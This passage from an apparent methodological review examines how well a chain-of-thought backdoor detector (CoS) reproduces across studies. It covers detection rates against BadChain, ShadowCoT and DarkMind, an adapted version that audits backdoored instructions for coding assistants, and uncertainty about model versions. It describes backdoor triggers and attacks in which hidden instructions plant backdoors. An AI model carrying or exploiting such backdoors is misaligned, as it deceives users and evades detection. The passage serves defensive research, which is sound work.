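
The agreement is weak evidence because the original range is 39 points wide. A rate chosen at random between 0% and 100% would fall inside it 39% of the time. The other triggers that Li and colleagues tried widen the range further. On GSM8K with GPT-4o, CoS had a recall of 89% when the trigger was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and 41% when it was a writing style.

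The two teams may also have run different detectors under the same name. Zhao and colleagues describe CoS as a prompt that makes the model re-verify its reasoning, with a flag when the steps contradict the final answer. That contradiction check matches one of the three rules the original judge applies to multiple-choice questions. Their description doesn't mention a demonstration, and if they left it out, their version was closer to the self-reflection baseline, which caught less than half as many triggered inputs on CSQA as CoS did. But the description is only one sentence long, so their prompt may have contained more.

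The size of the victim models could also have lowered the rate. Li and colleagues doubt that CoS would be feasible on small language models, because these may not reason well enough. Every model in the ShadowCoT experiments is in the size range Li and colleagues meant, so Zhao and colleagues were partly testing CoS outside its intended conditions.

Then there is the denominator. Zhao and colleagues used 800 adversarial inputs and define the detection rate as the share of "adversarial generations" flagged. That could mean all triggered inputs or only those on which the attack worked. Their version of BadChain had an average ASR of 80.1% across four pairs of model and task. If the same ASR applied in the detection test and the 48.3% refers to all triggered inputs, the recall over successful attacks could be anywhere from about 35% to 60%:

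- If CoS flagged every failed attack, it flagged (48.3 − 19.9) / 80.1 = 35% of the successful ones.
- If it flagged no failed attacks, it flagged 48.3 / 80.1 = 60% of the successful ones.

Sampling error is a much smaller problem. With 800 independent inputs, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. In the same test, CoS also detected 32.5% of samples from DarkMind, another older attack, and the 16-point gap between the two attacks is too large to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues used the same version of CoS for both attacks, so comparing the attacks is more informative than comparing the two papers.

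We can't attribute a gap to any one difference between the papers, and it isn't clear that there is a gap. Smaller models may have lowered the rate while a looser rule for contradictions raised it. Without a false positive rate, we also can't tell how much of the 48.3% is due to the backdoor.

### From checking answers to auditing instructions

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed CoS further in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*. They study assistants that a developer creates by writing instructions for an existing model, without training it. A malicious developer can hide a backdoor in those instructions. The researchers test their own attack of this kind against several defences, including CoS.

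Chen and colleagues use CoS to inspect the developer's instructions before anyone deploys the assistant. An auditor model checks the instructions twice, first by reading them directly and then by analysing them step by step. In the second check, it considers a possible trigger condition, the behaviour the trigger would cause and the behaviour on clean tasks. It flags the instructions if it finds something suspicious in either check.

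This changes three basic features of the method. The auditor judges a set of instructions instead of a single input. The defender has to be able to read those instructions, whereas Li and colleagues designed CoS for users of a third-party service who can't. The auditor also looks for triggers, while the original demonstration deliberately avoids any mention of an attack. The adapted version is a reasonable tool for a platform that reviews assistants before publishing them, but its score does not measure how well the original CoS performs.

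With GPT-5.4, the adapted CoS flagged the backdoored instructions in 20% of its verdicts for a task of finding vulnerabilities in code, and in 40% for each of three other coding tasks. All the miss rates in this test are multiples of 20%, which would fit five repeated verdicts per task, so the difference between 20% and 40% could be a single verdict. One in five has a 95% Wilson interval of about 4% to 62%, and the true uncertainty is greater because repeated verdicts on the same instructions are not independent.

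It is also unclear whether the step-by-step analysis helped. Across four models and the same four tasks, a plain auditing prompt without it flagged between 0% and 40% of the verdicts on the same kind of attack. In an earlier test on BadChain's instructions, GPT-5.4 with a plain auditing prompt flagged 80% and raised no false alarms on clean instructions. That is higher than any rate Li and colleagues report for CoS on BadChain with "cf", but only the auditor could read the attacker's instructions, which is enough to explain the difference.

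Chen and colleagues also list false positive rates of 0% to 4% in the CoS rows of their results. Here the term means the share of inputs without a trigger on which the backdoored model still gives the attacker's output. It measures how often the backdoor misfires, not how often the adapted CoS raises a false alarm. Readers could easily misread these rates because, in the paper's earlier test, the same term means the share of clean instructions that the auditor wrongly flags.

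Other methods have changed in the same way as CoS. ONION began as a filter for suspicious words in a user's input. Chen and colleagues apply it to instructions and replace its GPT-2 model with one trained on code, while Zhao and colleagues cite it as the basis for a filter that scores the model's *output*. Chen and colleagues also adapt PeerGuard, in which several AI agents check each other's reasoning, so that one model plays several reviewers. Researchers have to make such changes when a method doesn't fit their setting, but readers can't see them in a table that lists only the original names.

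### Which model was it?

A team that kept every part of CoS would still need to know which model to run it on. Li and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 as their victim models. They cite a 2020 paper about GPT-3 for the first two and the product's home page for Gemini. Companies update and retire hosted models, so a name like "Gemini" can refer to different systems at different times.

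The choice of model affects the results. On CSQA with "cf" as the trigger, CoS detected 92% of triggered inputs with GPT-4, 85% with GPT-3.5, 79% with Llama 3 and 71.5% with Gemini. If a replication with a later Gemini model got 85%, the difference could come from a change in the model, a change in the attack or a mistake, and nobody could rerun the original to find out which.

The label "GPT-4" is uncertain, because the paper gives the same CoS results on CSQA and ARC for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the two models had identical true rates and each test used a separate sample of 100 questions, the recalls and false positive rates on both datasets would all match by chance about once in 6,000 attempts. A chance match would be more likely if both tests used the same questions, but it is more likely still that the paper reports one set of results under two names.

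If that set comes from GPT-4, the comparison with self-reflection may mix two models. If it comes from GPT-4o, the comparison is sound, but the main results labelled "GPT-4" may also come from GPT-4o. Anyone repeating the work has to guess which model to use.

The judge, also GPT-4, is a second source of uncertainty. If a later version judges the same reasoning more strictly, both recall and the false positive rate could rise even when the victim's outputs are identical. If the original outputs were saved, another team could run a new judge on them to separate the effect of changes in the judge from that of changes in the victim.

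Chen and colleagues give more detail, naming versions such as Claude-Sonnet-4.6, Gemini-3-Flash and Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512 and stating that they queried the models between 25 December 2025 and 24 March 2026. Readers can therefore check whether a later result comes from the same version, although hosted models may still be withdrawn. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by using open models, whose weights other teams can store. But they don't say which of these models they used for the detection test, so anyone replicating the test would have to try several.

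### Evidence that methods do reproduce

Disagreements between papers don't show that the original results were wrong. Abad and colleagues criticise how the field evaluates defences, but they praise the methods they ran. They write that their success in integrating and reproducing these methods shows how rigorous and transparent the methods are.

This is encouraging, but they chose defences with public code that ran and favoured those that were easy to integrate. Wu and colleagues made a similar choice for BackdoorBench, leaving out methods that had too many settings or gave varying results even with the same settings. Both projects therefore selected methods that were likely to reproduce, so we can't infer from them how often a randomly chosen method would. There is least evidence about the roughly 20% of papers without code.

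Second, getting a method to run is different from matching its published numbers. Abad and colleagues combined the original code with datasets, attacks and models they chose themselves, so most of their experiments test whether a defence works under new conditions. They don't compare their results with the original figures under the original conditions, as a strict reproduction would.

Spectral signatures still detected dead-code triggers with high recall on a newer model, but did not do so with a new trigger. A detector's results can therefore be reproducible for one attack and unreliable for another, and a paper that tests only the second attack gives the impression that the original claim doesn't hold at all.

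### Do incentives explain low baseline scores?

If researchers tune their own detector carefully but barely tune the older ones they compare it with, the baseline scores will tend to be too low. Abad and colleagues link rushed and fragmented evaluations to the pressure to publish quickly, but they don't measure whether that pressure affects how researchers tune baselines.

Their own experiments suggest a less suspicious explanation, that default settings can produce weak baselines whoever runs them. They had no new defence to promote, but using the defaults still gave them results they consider too low for several methods. A low score in a competitor's paper is therefore evidence of bias only if the competitor tuned their own method and left the others at their default settings.

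Researchers who propose a new attack want detectors to miss it, which gives them little reason to tune the detectors well. But they also want older attacks to look easier to catch. Zhao and colleagues present their attack as harder to detect than BadChain, so a high detection rate on BadChain helps their case. Tuning CoS badly would have lowered its scores on both attacks and could have narrowed the gap between them. We therefore can't tell from incentives alone whether the 48.3% is too high or too low.

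The hypothesis remains plausible, but the comparisons available for CoS can't test it. They differ in the victim model, the task, the trigger and the rules for flagging, and any one of these could change the score. To isolate the effect of tuning, two teams would have to run the same version of the detector on the same inputs and differ only in how much effort they put into its settings.
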